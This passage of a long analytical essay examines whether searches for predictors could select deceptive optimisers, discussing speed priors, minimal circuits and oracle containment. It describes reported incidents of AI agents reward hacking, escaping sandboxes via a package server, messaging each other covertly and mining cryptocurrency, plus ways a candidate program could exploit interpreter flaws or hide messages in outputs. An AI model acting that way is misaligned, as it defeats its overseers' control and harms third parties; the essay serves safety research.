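This further training can greatly increase a model's abilities without making it a better compressor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss, another name for log-perplexity, doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, was replying to OpenAI). IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on that reply, gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with abilities measured on an index that combines many benchmarks:

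| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the best compressor of the four, but o1 and o3 score higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. According to IT之家, Kaplan also warns that badly designed rewards can lead agents to chase scores or acquire the wrong goals. In practice, then, much of the danger that the 2008 discussion looked for in the search for predictors comes from reinforcement learning, a second search that developers run afterwards.

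Legg was right that a very capable predictor can be as passive as GZIP while it learns, and that the trouble would start when people modified a passive machine to get more out of it, as an industry now does. But pretraining is very different from the safe method he proposed, context tree weighting, which only fills in tables of counts. Gradient descent builds procedures that researchers can explain only in part, so in this respect the systems people built are closer to the search Yudkowsky described.

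No search has itself selected a self-improving AI for how well it predicts, which is the part of Yudkowsky's scenario that hasn't happened. Agents have instead come from further training and added software, and people have deliberately set up self-improvement. A better compressor makes those later steps easier. OpenAI also expects models with lower perplexity to be more aware of when someone is training or evaluating them, which is part of what a deceptive predictor would need.

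In *What just happened?* (2026), a retrospective on AI alignment, Richard Ngo wrote that events had vindicated the "prosaic AGI" intuition, the idea that people could build human-level AI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. One commenter on the piece recalled that MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, had once planned to build a self-improving friendly AI with a small team, though others disputed how long it had kept to this plan. The 2008 search scenario has held up better than that plan because it allowed for a powerful algorithm that nobody understood. Ngo also mentioned a series of autonomous hacking incidents, so break-ins by AI systems are no longer hypothetical, but they require something that carries out the system's outputs.

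### Internal optimisers in trained networks

A base model that takes no actions might still contain an internal optimiser. Researchers have looked for one by examining the numbers inside trained networks, and the clearest results come from games.

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search. They replaced its internal values for one square at a time with values from a slightly different position. The network's choice of move got worse most when the square mattered later in the best line of play, for example as the destination of the network's second move. In positions with a single clearly best line, they could also predict that second move from the internal values with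 92% accuracy.

Cruz extended this work in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025) and found signs that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and takes more than one line of play into account. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position. Leela's network was trained partly to predict which moves its own explicit search would choose, so training for prediction did produce some look-ahead here. But predicting the output of a search is about as favourable a task for producing look-ahead as one could pick.

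There is more detailed evidence from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck for good. *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied a network that had learned to play from rewards alone, with no planner built in. It solved more puzzles when the researchers gave it extra time to compute before its first move. In hard positions, it sometimes walked in circles, which gave it more time to compute before it had to push a box. The researchers could predict its future moves from its internal values and change its behavior by altering those values.

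A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains much of how the network plans. The network extends possible paths both forwards and backwards, gives them strengths that act like estimates of their value, and drops the weaker ones. This differs from a textbook search in some ways, such as handling each box separately, but the network fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser quite well. It is a counterexample to any general claim that gradient descent can't produce an optimiser. Vendrov had allowed for exceptions where no shortcut beats searching, and Sokoban may well be one.

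The Sokoban network has about 1.3 million weights, which take up about 21 million bits at 16 bits each, and the planner is only part of the network. In a compressor for terabytes of data, an internal optimiser of this size could easily save more bits than it adds if it helped with enough of the predictions. The Sokoban network's goal, though, concerns only the boxes on the board.

For networks trained purely to predict, the best evidence concerns learning. Li and Teng describe training as an outer process that changes the weights and may give rise to an inner one, which adapts to each new text while the weights stay fixed. Von Oswald and colleagues identified such an inner process in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023). Suppose the text consists of pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, followed by a new x, and the task is to predict the matching y. One way is to fit a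 line y = wx. If w starts at 0, one step of gradient descent with step size η on the squared error (halved, to keep the formula simple) gives

w = η × the sum of xᵢyᵢ

and the prediction for the new x is then

wx = η × the sum of yᵢ × (xᵢx).

With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.2, w is 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so the prediction for x = 3 is 6. The second formula adds up the earlier answers, each weighted by how well its x matches the new one. A simplified version of attention, which transformers use to combine information from different parts of a text, computes this kind of sum. When von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers on such problems, the trained networks made almost the same predictions as gradient descent.

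A search for good predictors can find a program that contains a learning algorithm, and that algorithm reduces an error, which makes it an internal optimiser of a narrow kind. The algorithm doesn't improve its own method, because each new text restarts the same procedure. Large language models may not work this way. In *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi compared learning from examples in the text with actual gradient descent, using a model trained on ordinary text. They found that the two respond differently to the order of the examples and change the model's predictions in different ways.

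*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, provides some evidence of planning in a large language model. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Before the model began the second line, its internal values already represented candidates for the final word, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The plan extended only to the end of the line. The model had also been trained further after pretraining, so the result doesn't establish that pretraining alone produced the planning.

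## How a candidate program could act outside the search

A plan inside a network has no effect until something carries it out. Yudkowsky's break-in therefore requires that a candidate program have some way to act outside its own calculation, and that doing so improve its score.

### How outside access could improve a score

A program with access outside the search could predict better by reading the answer, using outside computing power, or changing the events it has to predict. How much each would help depends on how the search scores programs.

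When the data is a recorded file, a candidate could reduce its description length by far the most by reading a copy of that file. The Hutter Prize record is about 886 million bits. The prize's Wikipedia text is online, and a download command like the earlier one for *Hamlet* takes only about 240 bits. A candidate that used the command could give every symbol a probability of almost 100%, so its total description length might be a few hundred bits. Even if a file isn't online, the scorer has a copy, perhaps on the same disk.

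Borrowed computing power would save far fewer bits than the download command. Suppose a thousand hijacked computers let a program save another 0.01 bits per character. On a billion characters, that is 10 million bits, which could easily exceed the length of the code that does the hijacking. But the download command is far shorter than that code and saves almost 90 times as much, so a search able to find the hijacking program would probably have found the download command long before.

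As with the forecasts of bank failures, a candidate can improve its compression by changing events only if the data is live. It could overwrite a recorded file with zeros to make it easier to predict, but comparing the file with a copy stored elsewhere would expose this. Suppose the task is to predict hourly readings from an office thermometer, and each reading is equally likely to be any of 16 values, so encoding it takes 4 bits. A program that could hold the heating at one temperature would save nearly all of those bits, or about 35,000 over a year.

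Live data can also reward the other two kinds of access. A reading may reach another computer before it reaches the predictor, and a company's results exist in draft before anyone publishes them. Extra computing power also helps if the forecast is ready in time.

The *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark* require the decompressor to run without a network connection, and its size counts towards the total, along with any dictionaries or other files it needs. This removes most of the gain from looking up a recorded file. A program that downloaded the text during compression could not download it again during decompression, and if it saved the text for later, those bytes would count too.

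Even if the decompressor has no network input, the compressor could try a million different settings on other people's machines and store the best ones in a few bytes for the decompressor to read. The Hutter Prize prevents this by banning network input for the compressor too.

A search may score candidates without running the decoder to restore the file. It can add up −log₂ p for the probabilities that each candidate reports, which gives the same total for a legitimate predictor. Under this scoring, a candidate that can look up the answer gets the full benefit of doing so.

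| How the search scores candidates | Reading the answer | Borrowing computing power | Changing events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded file, from reported probabilities | Saves almost everything | Can help | No gain |
| Recorded file, restored offline from files that count | No gain | Can help during compression | No gain |
| Live data | Can help if the answer exists somewhere early | Can help | Can help |

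### What a candidate needs in order to act

These gains matter only if a candidate can reach something outside the search. Cohen and Hutter argue that an internal optimiser need not model its effects on Earth. Their argument concerns whether a program would try to act there, but its ability to do so depends mostly on how the search runs it.

The safest arrangement is a small language with no instructions for outside contact, such as the one in Agüera y Arcas and colleagues' soup, where none of the ten instructions could open a file or contact another computer. An interpreter, a program that carries out another program's instructions one at a time, can run such a language. If the interpreter gives each candidate separate memory and returns only probabilities, every candidate is a pure function, meaning that it turns data into numbers and changes nothing else. No sequence of the ten instructions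 would give a candidate access to files or other computers, however long the search runs.

At the other extreme, a search could run candidates as native code, which the processor executes directly, on a machine connected to the internet. Native code can open files, start other programs and send data by making requests to the operating system, as a web browser does. A candidate could therefore act outside the search through correctly formed requests, without breaking anything. A sandbox makes this harder by blocking most requests.

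Interpreters and sandboxes can have flaws. For example, an interpreter might give each candidate 65,536 memory cells but not check the cell numbers. A candidate that writes to cell 70,000 may change the interpreter's own memory, and writing certain values there could cause actions that the language was designed to exclude. Testing finds many such mistakes, and a formal proof can rule out some kinds, but only in the parts of the system it covers.

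Pretraining is close to the safe end because no setting of a network's weights adds an instruction for sending data. The software around the network can have flaws, but a network that only returns probabilities has very little opportunity to reach them.

Even a pure function has physical effects, because it runs on a physical machine. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argued that an AI cannot achieve the goal of affecting the world only through its answers, since electrons move through the chips and a spinning hard drive exerts a slight gravitational pull on everything nearby. The drive might shift objects outside the room by the width of a neutron, and such disturbances can grow, as they do in the weather. A commenter recalled that programmers used to race the much larger drives of earlier decades by making them inch across the floor.

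This is a good objection to a goal of having no effects, but it doesn't give a candidate program much of a way to act outside a compression search. Yudkowsky noted that the AI may not find the effects easy to control. To improve its score on a recorded file, a candidate would also need to get something useful back from outside in a form it could read.

### Why guided searches find more ways out

Random programs are quite good at exposing flaws. Programmers use this in fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs to see which ones crash it. But a crash doesn't improve a candidate's predictions. To benefit, the candidate has to trigger the flaw in a controlled way, find the answer and turn it into probabilities. If this takes 300 specific bits, it is far beyond the 100 or so that a blind search can reach.

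The search could find a much shorter exploit. Blind search can also cause accidents, for example by running a candidate that fills the disk or crashes the machine, though this is far less serious than taking over the internet.

A guided search does better if partial success improves the score, and reading the answer often improves it gradually. Suppose a faulty instruction takes 20 bits and reveals the next character of the file. If other candidates use 1 bit per character, a candidate with this instruction scores better once it has used the instruction on more than 20 characters. Later candidates can then improve on it by using the instruction more often. Partial progress towards taking over other computers doesn't improve the score in this way, although a language model that writes the candidates may not need these early gains.

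### The circuit that picked up a radio signal

*The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the best-known case of a search using an unexpected outside signal. The engineer Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, out of ten transistors. The target was 25,000 cycles per second. A computer generated patterns of connections, set them up on a board of real components and measured the results.

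A random network of transistors rarely oscillates, so at first the search had no oscillators to improve. Layzell got it started by also rewarding strong output, even if it was only noise. Ten of 20 runs then produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

Some of the other circuits got high scores without oscillating steadily. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Each measurement lasted only two thousandths of a second, and the signals were stable enough over that time to look like steady oscillation. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and the electronic switches, which Layzell had included only to connect the transistors, became part of the receiver.

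The circuits used other things in the room too. In earlier experiments, some worked only while connected to the oscilloscope Layzell was using to observe them. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

None of these circuits had a goal or a model of the laboratory. The search kept whatever scored well, and it could reach the radio because the scoring rewarded circuits for amplifying noise.

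The main difference is that these circuits were analogue, so tiny changes in voltage could affect the result. A digital computer treats each voltage as either 0 or 1, which removes nearly all such influences. A software candidate would need to read some value that varies with its surroundings, such as a clock showing how long its own steps take. Other programs on the same machine can slow those steps, so the clock would give the candidate a little information about the other programs.

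Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio. A simulated circuit responds only to the influences that the experimenter has programmed, and nobody would have thought to include the computers across the room. When Layzell simulated some of the successful oscillators, they didn't oscillate. The same limit helps contain a search, because a candidate in a sound interpreter can use only what the language provides.

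### Agents that looked up the answers

Software agents are a closer parallel because they often have tools to look things up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "reward hacking", in which agents complete tasks in unintended ways to get a higher reward. Most of these hacks are simple, such as finding the answer on a public website or in a project's version history. The version history records changes to the code and can contain the correction the agent is meant to write.

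OpenAI also found a more elaborate case, in which an agent was asked to recreate a software package. The agent used an unknown flaw in the testing interface to reach the original package, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. A compressor that read the scorer's copy of the file would do much the same thing.

ExploitGym is a test in which agents have to break into software to retrieve a hidden answer. In July 2026, agents taking the test got out of OpenAI's sandboxes and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for solutions. In *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* (Doan and Anderson, 2026), Jingxuan He, one of the Berkeley researchers behind the test, says that earlier models had also cheated, but only within the sandbox and the code supplied with the tasks.

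The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet. Agents found ways to send their requests through this server and also used it to leave each other messages. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages, so this behavior arose mainly on tasks where ordinary methods had failed.

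The break-in did not improve their scores. Most of the agents had already worked out the hidden answer from code published online. They had also read that the public version of the test checks how an agent obtained the answer, so many of them kept looking for a proper solution, although OpenAI's own version had no such check.

Scoring rules therefore can't predict everything a selected program will do, but they are a better guide to what selection encourages. During one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the activity, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this. OpenAI thinks this reinforcement may have made the later behaviour more likely. If so, rewards for small look-ups could have led to a large look-up that earned none.

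This is the closest recorded case to the break-in Yudkowsky describes, because programs produced by a search used a network to break into other people's computers in pursuit of a score. But they were language models with tools for running commands, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to test their hacking ability. Candidates in a search for compressors aren't given a hacking task and don't need tools for running commands.

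### ROME and the cryptocurrency mining

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an Alibaba model that carries out programming and other practical tasks. Its developers used reinforcement learning and did not instruct the model to break into anything. They ran each task in its own sandbox and restricted the sandboxes' network access.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from servers being used to train an agent, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker, but the violations kept coming back, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was running code. In one case, the agent had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone get around the firewall. It had also used graphics processors intended for training to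 mine cryptocurrency.

The agent had not been asked to do any of this, and no task required it. The paper calls the actions "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, which suggests they were a means to something else. It is hard to see what mining could have been a means to, since it took computing power away from the training and the paper gives no evidence that it raised the agent's reward.

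ROME is therefore weak evidence that a search will select programs because they borrow computing power. It is better evidence that an agent able to run code may take harmful actions that its score doesn't explain. The paper's account of the incident has no figures for how often this happened, so such actions may have been common or extremely rare.

In this case, the team's first warning came from the firewall, not from the training curves. People running a compression search could likewise see the score improve steadily without knowing that a candidate was using the network, unless they monitored the network separately.

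ROME's developers responded by adding training examples in which an unsafe shortcut is available but the agent takes a safe path. In a compression search, it would be simpler to remove the candidate programs' access to anything outside the search.

### What isolation achieves

A compression search is much easier to isolate than ROME or OpenAI's agents. Those agents had to run tools, and OpenAI's had to install software, so complete isolation would have prevented some of their work. Scoring a compressor only requires reading a file and reporting a number. The people running the search can use a machine with no network connection, start each candidate in a fresh copy of the interpreter, and restore the file on a second machine.

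*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends such simple barriers for a machine that only answers questions. An AI without limbs can't break down a wall, though it might hack an advanced electronic lock. The paper suggests that people probably already know how to restrict a machine physically. This seems right for a compression search, but OpenAI's experience with its package server shows how easily one exception made for convenience can defeat the other barriers.

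With these precautions, a candidate can't look up the file, use other computers or affect events during its scoring run, unless the interpreter or the hardware has a flaw it can exploit. But afterwards, people take the winning program off the isolated machine and start using its predictions.

Restricting the output helps to some extent. The Oracle paper suggests limiting answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Each answer then carries at most 1.6 bits, so 1,000 answers could hide a message of about 200 characters. Probabilities with three digits carry about 10 bits each, so 1,000 of them could hide about 1,250 characters. But even a single wrong "yes" can do harm if someone bases an important decision on it.

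People can also check a random sample of the predictions, as the paper proposes, provided they choose the sample after the program has answered. If all 1,000 predictions in a sample are correct, the program is very likely to be correct more than 99% of the time. But the check would probably miss a deceptive predictor that gives a false forecast only on one important occasion. If one forecast in 100,000 is false, a sample of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of including it.

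People may also run the candidate program's output. A commenter under *Dreams of Friendliness* imagined a confined AI whose users ask it how to harvest grain more efficiently. It tells them to build a robot and supplies the design and the program. Once they run that program, the AI's code is operating outside its confinement, and the AI didn't have to find a flaw in that confinement. The same can happen with a compressor if people use its predictions to generate software.

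Legg suggested using his prediction machine to forecast financial markets, where he said Jim Simons had made $3 billion in the previous year from a company that used computers to find statistical patterns. A fund that trades heavily on a program's forecasts will move the prices the program is forecasting. If the fund's managers then choose the next version by how well it predicts those prices, they are scoring programs on live data, and a program can score better by moving prices toward its forecasts, even if the original search was completely isolated.

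## Limits on running time, size and the kind of program allowed

Isolating a search doesn't change which program it selects, so another precaution is to restrict the programs it can choose from, for example by limiting their running time. A time limit could favor a plain predictor, which skips the steps a deceptive one needs to work out that predicting well serves its goal.

### The speed prior

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed weighting programs by speed as well as length, for reasons that had nothing to do with safety. Schmidhuber thought that Solomonoff's approach, which puts no limit on the time and memory behind the data, assumed too little to support practical prediction. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied a simple variant:

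S(x) = the sum of 2^−length(p) / t(p) over all programs p that print x

Here t(p) is the number of steps the program takes to print the data x. Doubling the running time halves a program's weight, just as one extra bit of length does. In Schmidhuber's original version, an extra bit reduces the weight as much as quadrupling the running time does, so running time matters even less.

Filan and colleagues proved that if a reasonably fast program generates the sequence, the number of errors their variant makes grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. But calculating the prior exactly is impractical, because the time needed for n symbols can grow roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ.

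The time penalty is too mild to exclude agents. A program that runs a billion times slower is penalized by only about 30 bits. In the earlier example based on Wei Dai's argument, the agent was 8,000 bits shorter than the method it invents, so it could run almost 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ times slower and still have more weight.

The speed prior removes the advantage of an agent that finds its answers by brute force. Leaving 50 bits out of a program and trying all 2⁵⁰ possibilities saves 50 bits of length, but the extra running time adds a 50-bit penalty. *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* (2018) gives an informal argument, which it calls "very fake", that deceptive predictors get little weight under this prior. A reply mentioned Gaussian elimination, a short, fast method for solving linear equations. With 1,000 yes-or-no unknowns, brute force might need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts, while elimination takes at most about a billion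 steps, a penalty of 30 bits. An inner search can therefore be worth its running time if it is much better than brute force, as any capable agent's would be.

### Minimal circuits

A stricter limit applies to the total number of operations. A logic gate combines one or two bits into a new bit, for example by outputting 1 only if both inputs are 1. A circuit connects these gates without loops, so each gate works once per input. The number of gates therefore measures both the circuit's size and the work it does. The minimal circuit for a task is the one that solves it with the fewest gates.

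Suppose the task is to output the majority of three bits a, b and c. The circuit (a and b) or (a and c) or (b and c) checks every pair and takes five gates. The circuit (a and b) or (c and (a or b)) gives the same output with four gates.

Christiano asked in *Open question* (2018) whether minimal circuits are free of deceptive predictors. He suspected that they are. If part of a circuit works out whether it should predict well, we could replace that part with a fixed "yes". The new circuit would be smaller and could never decide to predict badly. The agent also has to do the actual work of predicting, so a circuit for that work must already exist inside the larger one. (Cohen and Hutter later made a similar argument about trained networks.)

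The agent's reasoning may be hard to separate from its predicting. In the extreme case, the agent is obfuscated, so its circuit gives the same outputs but nobody can efficiently work out how. The natural way to prove Christiano's conjecture is to describe a procedure that turns any circuit containing a deceptive predictor into a smaller circuit for the same task. Christiano explained that no efficient procedure can do this for an obfuscated agent. The smaller circuit might still exist, so this rules out an easy proof but doesn't disprove the conjecture.

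A real search probably couldn't find the minimal circuit. If describing each gate takes 10 bits, a blind search with a limit of 100 bits can reach circuits of at most ten gates. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* cites a result by Santhanam which implies that, if an unproven conjecture is true, an efficient way to find minimal circuits would make private-key cryptography impossible. We should therefore expect real searches to return circuits that are small but not minimal, and the extra gates could carry out the reasoning that Christiano wanted to exclude.

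### Hubinger's argument

Evan Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that even a truly minimal circuit might not be safe. He made two assumptions:

1. For some varied set of tasks, the smallest circuit that reaches a given average score works by learning. It searches for a program that does well on the task at hand and then runs that program.
2. On at least one of those tasks, the search finds a deceptive program.

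For example, suppose each task supplies 20 labelled examples and asks for the label of a new one. The first three tasks are telling cats from dogs, spotting forged signatures and identifying spam. A ready-made circuit for each task takes 10,000 gates, and a general learning circuit takes a million. Ready-made circuits for these three tasks take about 30,000 gates altogether, so the minimal circuit would not include the learning circuit. For 1,000 such tasks, ready-made circuits take about 10 million gates, ten times as many as the learning circuit.

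The limit on gates favours a search that uses few gates, but the search that uses the fewest doesn't necessarily find the program that needs the least computation for each task. It may stop at the first program that fits the 20 examples. Suppose that, for the spam task, this program is an agent that labels the examples correctly so that the circuit will use it. The circuit then runs the agent on the new message. Christiano's shortcut no longer works, because the circuit finds the agent while running, so the agent isn't a part of the circuit that we could remove.

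Hubinger combines the set into a single task in which one of the original tasks is chosen at random and its rules and rewards apply. A circuit's expected score on the combined task is its average score on the originals. The same circuit is therefore minimal for both the set and the combined task, and it sometimes produces deceptive behaviour.

Hubinger noted that, in a sense, this circuit has the right goal, since it looks for a program that solves each task. But limiting the circuit does not guarantee anything about the programs it finds.

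### Objections to the argument

One commenter pointed out that the proof uses no facts about deception. If we replace "deceptive" with "prints the number 7", every step still works. The proof also doesn't use the assumption that the circuit learns. It shows only that if the minimal circuit for a set of tasks has some property on one of them, then some single task has a minimal circuit with that property. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general, but replied that the story about learning makes its assumptions plausible for deception. This is fair, but it means the case depends almost entirely on two unproven assumptions.

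Another commenter questioned the first assumption. People use machine learning to recognise images because they don't know how to write a direct program, but such a program would be faster. The minimal circuit could therefore identify the task and apply the right solution without any learning.

Hubinger answered that storing the answers doesn't work when there are too many tasks, because stored answers count toward a circuit's size. For example, to find the lowest point of any bowl-shaped curve, following the slope downhill should take fewer gates than storing the answer for every curve. The commenter accepted that a table of answers would eventually become too large, but still expected direct rules of thumb to beat a general search.

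Some evidence supports the first assumption. Schmidhuber expected that a program solving one task after another might have to learn a better way of learning. The small transformers that von Oswald and colleagues trained to predict contained a learning procedure, but it only adjusts the slope of a line, so what it learns cannot be an agent.

The second assumption requires an inner search over programs complex enough to be agents, and nobody has shown that a minimal circuit would contain such a search. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that more capable models will very likely plan while they run. This planning would make complex inner searches more common, although planning actions is different from searching for programs.

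### Weighing speed against simplicity

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) suggests that a penalty on both length and time could work where either alone might fail. It compares three programs:

- The honest program stores the intended goal, or something close to it, and pursues it.
- The short deceptive program stores a simpler goal of its own. On each run it works out that it should pursue the intended goal for now.
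- The fast deceptive program stores its own goal, the intended one and a test for whether training is over, such as whether anyone has factored a particular 617-digit number.

The table uses invented numbers, and the search selects the program with the lowest total. The fast deceptive program is longer and slower than the honest one, so its total is higher. The short deceptive program is shorter but slower than the honest one, so the result depends on how many bits a given amount of running time adds to the total.

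| Program | Length | Running time | Total at 1 bit per doubling of time | Total at 1 bit per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10,500 bits | 1,000,000 steps | 10,520 bits | 11,500 bits |
| Short deceptive | 10,000 bits | 2,000,000 steps | 10,021 bits | 12,000 bits |
| Fast deceptive | 10,600 bits | 1,010,000 steps | 10,620 bits | 11,610 bits |

The post argues that storing a fact usually incurs a smaller penalty than working it out again on every run, though it admits this intuition is vague. The intuition is wrong for almost any realistic program under the speed prior, which adds only one bit of penalty each time the running time doubles. In the table, the short deceptive program scores better than the honest one, and it would still do so if it were a trillion times slower. Despite the post's title, its argument needs a much harsher penalty on time than Filan and colleagues'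 formula provides.

The post also suggests setting a low limit on running time and raising it only until some program does the task well. With a limit of 1.5 million steps, the short deceptive program in the table can't finish. The search then picks the honest program because it is shorter than the fast deceptive one.

This protection is weak if a program can store its conclusions. Hubinger points out in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) that a deceptive program with memory could work out the intended goal once and look it up afterwards. In a compression search, a program might use a million extra steps to do this at the start of a billion-character file, which averages 0.001 steps per character. Wiping its memory regularly would force it to repeat the reasoning, but would also erase whatever it had learned from the text.

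*Getting up to Speed* describes Paul Colognese's argument that limiting a program's average time per character is safer than limiting its maximum. If the maximum is 1,000 steps per character and most characters need only 100, the program has 900 spare steps on each of those. A limit on the average removes many of these spare steps, but it hardly affects reasoning that the program does only once.

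In practice, developers may also have trouble controlling how strongly training favours simplicity. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives a condition under which reinforcement learning can prefer a simpler solution to a better one:

difference in complexity > (n / log n) × difference in performance

As the amount of data, n, grows, a solution has to be simpler by a larger margin to make up for the same loss in performance. If it performs worse by 0.01, it has to be simpler by about 1.4 units when n is 1,000, but by about 720 when n is a million.

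The human brain is another reason to doubt that a preference for speed would exclude agents. Hubinger observes that the brain has plenty of memory but is slow at long chains of calculation, so it relies heavily on stored knowledge. He uses this to argue that a preference for speed needn't prevent a system from solving hard problems. It also shows that an agent can develop under severe limits on speed.

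### Making an inner search obey the same limit

Hubinger's argument would fail if the inner search also had to look for fast programs. *Getting up to Speed* treats this as the central problem for speed priors and reviews several attempts by James Lucassen to solve it.

One approach assumes that the inner search runs many programs in turn, a few steps at a time, and keeps adding new ones. Such a search tends to find programs that are both short and fast. But a small change in how often it adds new programs can make it select a completely different program, so it is hard to prove anything about the result.

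Another attempt allows each gate to send its output to only one place, which makes the circuit a tree. Different tasks then can't share gates, so if the part that handles one task is larger than necessary, the whole circuit is too. This seems to extend the limit to every part, but a tree can need far more gates. To decide whether the number of ones among 1,024 bits is odd, an ordinary circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates needs about 4,100 gates, while a tree needs more than a million because it has to recalculate any intermediate result it uses more than once.

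Lucassen also considered letting a model output a program instead of an answer, so that the outer search could time the program directly. This assumes that the task divides neatly into smaller tasks, and the fastest programs might still never reach the outer search.

A limit on length has a similar problem. Hubinger notes that even the simplest search procedure might not measure simplicity the same way as the search that selected it.

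### Limits on size

A search could also reject every program above a certain length. Nobody knows how short an agent can be, so the limit is hard to set. The Sokoban network, which contains a planner, takes up about 21 million bits. A limit low enough to exclude it would also exclude a language model with a billion weights, which takes up 16 billion bits.

Limiting the size of the initial program is not enough. The compressor nncp starts as a short program but trains a network with tens of millions of weights while it runs. The search would therefore also have to limit working memory, which would restrict how much a harmless predictor could learn.

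### Narrower classes of program

Another option is to choose a language that cannot express an agent. Context tree weighting comes close because it uses tables of counts.

A finite-state model is somewhat more flexible. It has a fixed set of internal states. Each new symbol moves it from one state to another, and the current state determines the prediction. A model with 1,024 states can store only 10 bits of information about its past input. When predicting closing brackets in computer code, it can't record which brackets are still open once they are nested too deeply.

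A finite-state machine with 1,024 states has very little room for planning. But a fixed number of states offers no protection if that number is large enough. A computer with 16 gigabytes of memory and no other storage is also a finite-state machine, with about 2 to the power of 128 billion states.

Some languages guarantee that every program halts, for example by requiring each loop to set its number of repetitions before it starts. This helps a search because no candidate can run forever, but it doesn't exclude agents. A chess program that looks exactly six moves ahead always halts, and so does a program that spends at most an hour planning a burglary. In any reasonably expressive language of this kind, we can write an interpreter that runs any other program for at most 10²⁰ steps, so the language contains a time-limited version of every possible agent.

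### Whether Legg's machine could learn Newton's laws

Near the end of the 2008 exchange, Yudkowsky asked whether Legg's machine could infer Newton's laws. He said that if it couldn't, it fell well short of an oracle, and he wondered what substantial role it could play before superintelligence.

Legg guessed that plain context tree weighting could not. He suggested adding a support vector machine, which predicts new cases by comparing them with selected past examples. The machine's predictions might then reflect Newton's laws without stating them. Another commenter was uncomfortable with the test because a system can use a regularity effectively without representing it as a separate belief.

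Plain context tree weighting lacks arithmetic rules, such as one that predicts how far a stone falls. Suppose a stone has fallen 0, 5, 20, 45 and 80 metres after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds. From the third on, each distance is twice the previous one, minus the one before that, plus 10, so the next is 2 × 80 − 45 + 10 = 125 metres. The same rule works if someone throws the stone downwards.

Context tree weighting looks for earlier occurrences of the same recent bits. If each distance takes 16 bits, two distances have about 4 billion possible combinations, and the pair 45 and 80 has never occurred before. The algorithm can use shorter contexts, but it cannot represent the addition and subtraction that make the rule work for new numbers. A table of every combination could approximate the rule, but filling it would require observing an impractically large number of falling stones.

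A severe limit on running time can also prevent a search from finding physical laws. In Hubinger's example, a program predicts the motion of spheres bouncing around in a cube. With 1,000 spheres, there are 499,500 pairs to check for collisions. If each sphere has only ten neighbours close enough to hit, there are about 5,000 neighbouring pairs, so a search that penalises running time will prefer a program that checks only those. That program's predictions fail once the spheres start to mix. More varied training data would reduce this problem, but real physics often has short laws that take a very long time to simulate, especially in quantum mechanics.

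### Classes between tables and arbitrary programs

Yudkowsky's question makes the trade-off look harsher than it is, because there are useful classes between context trees and arbitrary programs. Consider predictors of the form

next = a × last + b × previous + c

The five distances are enough to work out that a = 2, b = −1 and c = 10. This predictor has learned the rule for falling stones, but no values of a, b and c could make it an agent.

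However, a person had to choose the form of the equation. That form wouldn't work for planets, whose acceleration depends on the square of their distance from the Sun. We could add that relationship, but we would be supplying much of what Newton discovered. For weather, tides and many kinds of machinery, people already know useful equations, so a search can fit the unknown numbers without needing a language that could express an agent.

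Decision trees are another possibility. They reach an answer through a series of questions about the input, such as whether the pressure is falling. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied whether a defender can detect an altered function in classes like this. Their game works as follows:

1. An attacker chooses a function from the class.
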